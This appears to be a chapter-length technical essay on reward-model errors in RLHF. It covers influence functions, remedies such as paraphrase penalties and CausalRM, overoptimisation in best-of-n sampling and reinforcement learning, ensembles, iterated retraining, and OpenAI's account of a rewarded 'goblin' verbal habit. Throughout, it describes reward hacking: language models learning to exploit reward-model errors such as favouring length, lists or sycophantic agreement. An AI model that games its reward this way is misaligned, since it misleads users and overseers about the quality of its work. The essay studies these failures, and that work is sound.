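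The difference is large in the earlier coverage example, where 99 pairs had a feature difference of (1, 1) and one had (1, −1). For the same error, one gradient step on either kind of pair moves that pair's score gap by the same amount. After a full least-squares fit, however, raising the lone pair's reading by 1 raises its fitted gap by 1, while raising the reading for one of the 99 by 1 raises its fitted gap by only about 0.01, because the fit averages it with the other 98 readings.

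Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to a reward model based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each gradient had 42 million entries, so they compressed it to about 65,000 and approximated H⁻¹. The training set had 15,000 HH pairs on helpfulness. In one experiment they reversed 6.6 per cent of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another 4.2 per cent to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily.

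To find the labels they had reversed, they measured each training pair's influence on a validation set without the bias. The set for length contained 2,629 pairs in which the better response was concise, and the set for sycophancy contained 171 pairs in which the better response was helpful and objective. Influence scores identified the reversed labels better than GPT-4o or several standard methods for finding outliers did.

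Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original HH data. Human annotators examined 100 of the pairs it flagged and judged 47 mislabelled. Biased or careless labels are therefore a source of error in this widely used data set, though the sample doesn't show how much of a reward model's length bias they cause.

The other 53 pairs are more relevant to spillover. A correctly labeled pair can still increase the loss on concise answers, because training on it increases the reward for length. For example, a long answer may deserve to win on a difficult question, but the update also raises the scores of long answers to easy ones. Some of the 53 may be pairs like this. Others may have been flagged because of errors in the approximation, or because concise answers always win in the validation set, so the method can flag any pair in which a long answer rightly wins. Retraining without the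 53 would test their effect but might also remove useful information about when detail matters.

### Remedies and their costs

Wu and colleagues tried to make reward models less sensitive to wording by training them on paraphrases. For each response y they generated a paraphrase ỹ and added a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = a × ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

where a sets its strength. In a linear model, this penalty shrinks the weights along the difference between the two versions' features. It therefore provides information about directions that the original data may hardly cover. The table gives accuracy as a percentage on RewardBench pairs before and after the reWordBench changes.

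| Category | Original pairs, ordinary training | Original pairs, with penalty | Changed pairs, ordinary training | Changed pairs, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty raised accuracy on changed pairs in every category except safety, which the training data didn't explicitly cover. It also lowered accuracy on the original pairs in all four categories. Part of that loss may be harmless, since a model that ignores answer boxes also loses the correct judgments it made by relying on them. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples lowered accuracy on the original pairs less than the penalty did, but gave lower accuracy on changed pairs in all four categories.

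Oddly, the penalty did little to protect against paraphrasing in two categories. The accuracy lost to paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points for difficult chat and rose from 4.9 to 5.5 for reasoning. Most of the improvement in these categories was in handling changes the model hadn't seen in training, such as typing errors and distracting instructions.

CausalRM, a method from Yang and colleagues, splits the reward model's hidden representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them. A penalty limits how much information that part can carry. A second scoring layer is trained to predict preferences from the other part, and training also alters the representation to make those predictions fail.

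| Test data | Ordinary reward model (%) | CausalRM (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, same sources as training | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Mathematics, other sources | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| Chat, same source as training | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| Chat, other sources | 59.7 | 62.3 |

These averages include some small losses, such as a fall in accuracy from 60.2 to 58.4 per cent on the MATH problems. CausalRM's scores barely varied with the length of the solution. It lost only 1.7 points on the HH test sets when the opening phrase was planted, while the ordinary model lost 11.4.

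It isn't clear why the phrase affected CausalRM so little. The preference loss rewards a model for using any phrase that predicts the training labels, even an irrelevant one. The limit on information may explain much of the effect, since InfoRM, an earlier method with such a limit but no split representation, lost only 4.0 points in the same test. A stronger limit could also discard subtle features that people care about.

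Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people which option they preferred and which features mattered to their choice. Their method treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant and creates new pairs by swapping that feature's values between the two options while keeping the preference label.

In the earlier two-feature example, a long correct answer beat a short wrong one, and the update credited length as much as correctness. If the person says only correctness mattered, swapping the lengths produces a pair in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one. This is the pair that removed the credit for length in that example. With three irrelevant features, one human judgement yields up to seven extra pairs.

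Peng and colleagues tested the method with linear reward models on two tasks, choosing mushrooms and booking flights. It needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate rewards than learning from preferences alone, and in a study with people, the extra questions didn't significantly increase the effort. But the method needs a list of features whose values it can swap. Swapping the lengths of two written answers, for example, would require rewriting them, which could change their quality too. The method also goes wrong if a person forgets to mention something that matters.

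Remedies aimed at a single feature are also hard to verify. A common one fits a straight line to reward against length in a set of audit responses, then subtracts the slope times the length from each reward. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus equal to the square of the length, and the audit contains equal numbers of responses with lengths 1, 2 and 3. The fitted line has a slope of 4, so the correction subtracts four times the length. The corrected bonuses are −3, −4 and −3, which have no linear trend, so the model passes the audit even though a response of length 6 still gets a bonus of 12.

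Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that an auditor cannot determine from any score computed only on the audit responses whether a correction removed the bias, shifted reliance to another feature or made the true reward worse, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response. The auditor also has to test the responses that a system produces when it is optimized for high scores under the corrected model, and track several features at once. They reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none had been reported with the evidence needed to confirm success.

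## Optimising against a reward model's errors

A system that searches for high scores tends to find the responses that a reward model overrates, even when there are few of them. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of 10 errors averages about 1.5, the largest of 100 about 2.5, and the largest of 1,000 about 3.2.

The simplest search is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the response's true quality and the reward model's error. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 responses scores about 3.5. Half of that is error, but the response is still about 1.8 better than a random one. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead, the winning score rises to about 5.6, of which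 only 1.1 is quality.

In both cases, a longer search still improves the result on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that independent noise of this kind slows the improvement but never reverses it. If true quality falls with a longer search, the errors must have some other structure.

### What a shared error changes

Spillover gives the errors such a structure. Suppose 1 per cent of a language model's responses share a useless feature, and the reward model puts a wrong weight on that feature, so it scores all of them 5 when their true quality is −1. It scores every other response correctly.

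| Responses generated | Chance of returning a bad response | Average true quality of the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.30 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | −1.00 |

The average score rises all the way down the table, but true quality rises and then collapses. This is overoptimisation.

A lookup table with the same wrong scores on a random 1 per cent of responses would produce the same numbers, because best-of-n sampling depends only on how many responses have wrong scores. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself toward high-scoring responses, so it also matters what the wrongly scored responses have in common. If the errors are scattered, a response that scores too high on one prompt contains nothing that the model can reuse on the next. Independent errors average out to about 0.01 over 10,000 responses that contain some phrase,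 but a wrong weight of 0.2 on the phrase still adds 0.2 to the average, so training makes the phrase more common on every kind of prompt. Sampling again or averaging the scores of several paraphrases doesn't help if the new versions have the same feature.

### Tracking the true reward during optimisation

To test whether this happens in practice, researchers need to know the true reward throughout training. Asking people would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as chosen. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of the pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold model's.

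They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised language model and the original, which grows as the two models' response probabilities move apart. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n sampling: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β ln d)

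Here α sets the initial gain and β determines how soon it turns into a loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, a search that peaked at 1,000 responses would need about 50 billion to lose all its gains. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit on how fast divergence grows, because each step starts from the model that the last one produced.

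Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold reward well. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimising against them did less damage. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Consistent with the coverage argument, going over the same data four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, while using four times as much data improved it substantially.

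The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started out better, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The usual safeguard, a penalty on the divergence, only had the same effect as stopping optimisation early. It did not increase the gold reward at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

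The design also rules out wrong or conflicting labels as a cause of the fall, because the gold model defined the truth. The errors must have come from what the proxies learned from limited data with the features and capacity they had. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be extrapolation. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping. That would be spillover from ordinary answers to very long ones. They didn't test this explanation by changing the data, and the experiment can't measure how much error wrong labels would add in real training.

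### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They searched among n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. This peak was linear in √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40 per cent.

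For the smallest proxy, a formula with ln M fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse. The slow trend persisted with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed a third of them.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on the gain. If K is the divergence allowed, σ the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then

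gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence can't raise this limit without more comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 5.3, so the limit stops rising once K reaches about the divergence of best-of-500 sampling.

In the theory, every response has its own independent true reward, so comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third. Gains can therefore level off without any spillover, but the theory doesn't explain the later fall in true reward. The proxy in the proof scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, which is the average for a response nobody has compared. Optimising that proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. For true reward to fall, a reward model has to give high scores that the evidence doesn't justify, and an obvious way to do that is to carry over credit from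 other responses.

### Low average error, large loss

Like high accuracy on random pairs, a low average error guarantees little about how accurate a reward model will be once a language model is optimised against it. Suppose the average size of the reward model's errors is 0.01 on responses from the original language model. The error could be 10 on one response in 1,000 and zero on the rest. A language model that learned to write only the responses with errors would raise the average error to 10, with a KL divergence from the original of ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

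Reinforcement learning often moves a language model much further from the original. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports results at divergences above 200. A divergence of 200 is enough for the model to write only responses that together had a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷ under the original model, so no test set drawn from the original would include one of them.

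Regret is how far a system's true reward falls short of that of the best available behaviour. In Zhu and colleagues' four-action problem, the cautious method keeps regret low only if the data cover the behaviour the system should learn.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, the accuracy of the 25 reward models typically varied by about one percentage point or less. Yet the highest-scoring of 16 responses differed more than half the time between two reward models from different pretraining runs. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

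Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out data are about equally robust, whatever their size or amount of training data. Both findings can be true, because most of the results in that comparison were averages over several seeds. Two models can lose the same amount of true reward while overrating different responses.

### Averaging several reward models

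If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should make each mistake harder to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models on summarising Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. Summaries chosen by a single reward model of 3 billion parameters beat the original language model's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time. Summaries chosen by an ensemble won 87.3 per cent of the time when its members shared a pretraining run and 90 per cent when they were pretrained separately.

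In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores sometimes fell while the training reward was still rising. This happened most with single models. With separately pretrained ensembles, it happened only at the smallest size, 220 million parameters. But the judge had been trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging, and may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation when the judge was a language model that hadn't been trained on those data.

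Some errors survived in every ensemble. In the human data for a chat assistant, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, or with any of three of its five members, about half the responses were lists. Raters hadn't favoured lists overall, so the reward models probably rewarded them for some other reason, such as features that lists share with good answers. But raters could still have preferred lists among otherwise similar answers.

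In the summarisation task, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and training doubled the length of the language model's summaries. The reward models had learned to favour length from this small difference, and they continued to favour it at lengths far beyond those in their data. A third case is less clearly a learning error. When the reward measured only whether a summary was consistent with its source, the language model learned to write short summaries with few numbers. Such summaries do contain fewer mistakes, but the reward left out something else that readers want.

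The linear model trained only on a comparison in which a long correct answer beats a short wrong one shows why members of an ensemble share errors. If five such models start from small random weights of about 0.1, after 1,000 repetitions their weights on length will all be near 3.8 and differ by only about 0.1. This near-agreement would look like confidence, even though the comparison provides no evidence that length matters. Random starting weights reveal directions that the data leave open only if they are large enough relative to the changes made in training.

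Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help. If J members have errors of variance σ² with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × ( 1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J )

As members are added, this falls towards ρσ² but never below it. The table applies the formula to the opening example and shows the average size of the largest error among 100 responses when the errors follow a bell curve.

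| Members | Uncorrelated errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Developers sometimes treat disagreement among an ensemble's members as a sign of error and subtract a penalty for it. Disagreement reflects only the part of the error that members don't share. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared part can't be detected from the scores alone. If all the members overrate a response by 2, their scores are exactly what they would be if the response were 2 better and no member had overrated it. Detecting the shared error takes outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a program that checks the answer.

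Their tests on real reward models were small, but the results were consistent with the theory. Four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another test, each system chose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, which the researchers could check for correctness. Averaging five models raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a single model (interval 0.3 to 5.8) and substantially reduced the overstatement in the winning scores. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores chose correct answers significantly more often than the plain average. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so the test is weak evidence about stronger systems.

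### Retraining on the system's own responses

Developers can also collect new labels on the optimised language model's responses. If the language model has learned to exploit an error in the reward model, many of its responses will do so, and people will mark those responses as worse than the alternatives.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that, if k rounds of retraining divide the distance d equally, the final gold reward rises by βd ln k. Using two rounds instead of one therefore adds 0.69βd, while using four instead of three adds 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that each round continues from the last language model and that α and β stay the same.

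Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of proxy training and reinforcement learning, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter language model and proxies with 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, they collected labels for responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy from the same starting point, and ran reinforcement learning for 6,000 steps. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below its starting level at divergences above about 200. In the fourth, the gold reward stayed positive when each round had restarted from the original language model. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank with each round, though most methods gained little after the third.

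Training each proxy on the data from all rounds worked best, though this could be because it used the most data. But proxies trained only on the latest round's data, with no more pairs than in round one, also did much better than the first proxy. Labels on the language model's current responses therefore seem to help even when the amount of data doesn't increase.

Starting each round from the latest language model was risky, contrary to the assumption behind Gao and colleagues' formula. Once a model had overoptimised, it often failed to recover even with a better proxy. The average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the model's responses having become too uniform, with little variety for reinforcement learning to select from. Restarting each round from the original language model was more reliable. The formula may have been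 too optimistic because it divides one fixed distance among the rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran each round at full length.

A repair can also cause a new error. A reward model might have weights of 0.5 on correctness, 0.5 on length and 0 on citations. The language model has learned to write long wrong answers that happen to contain citations. A person prefers a short correct answer without citations to one of these. With a step size of 1, the update changes the weights to 1, 0 and −0.5. This removes the credit for length, but the reward model now penalises citations, including those in correct answers.

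The next round may not fix this. If the language model avoids citations because they lower its score, the new responses will rarely contain any, and people will have little chance to show that they like them. Retraining on a system's own responses tends to correct overrated features, because the system produces them often, but it can leave underrated ones uncorrected. Keeping older data helps if it includes good answers with citations.

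It is unclear how often repairs do this in real reward models. Wolf and colleagues found that the proxy and gold score distributions drifted apart again at high divergence in every round. Either the new proxy had new errors, or the language model had reached old ones that it hadn't exploited before. Scoring one fixed set of responses with each round's proxy would help to separate the two explanations. As part of a hypothesis about why systems exploit rewards, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the language model and its evaluator may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

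### A verbal habit that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a quirk that was rewarded in training and appeared in its released models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common. With GPT-5.4, the company traced much of the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response.

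OpenAI then compared responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the data sets examined. This is good evidence that the reward favoured the words. The account doesn't cover how the reward came to favour them, or whether the reward came from a model trained on human comparisons. Spillover between training examples could have caused the preference, but so could instructions to use playful language.

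The evidence for spillover in the language model is stronger. Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one condition to the other. Shared parameters would directly produce such a transfer.

A habit can also spread when a model's rewarded responses become training data for later models. OpenAI describes this loop and found many creature words in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Even a lookup table would copy the habit if its training examples contained it. OpenAI doesn't report a run that removed only the reward or only the recycled examples, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

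OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress such mentions.
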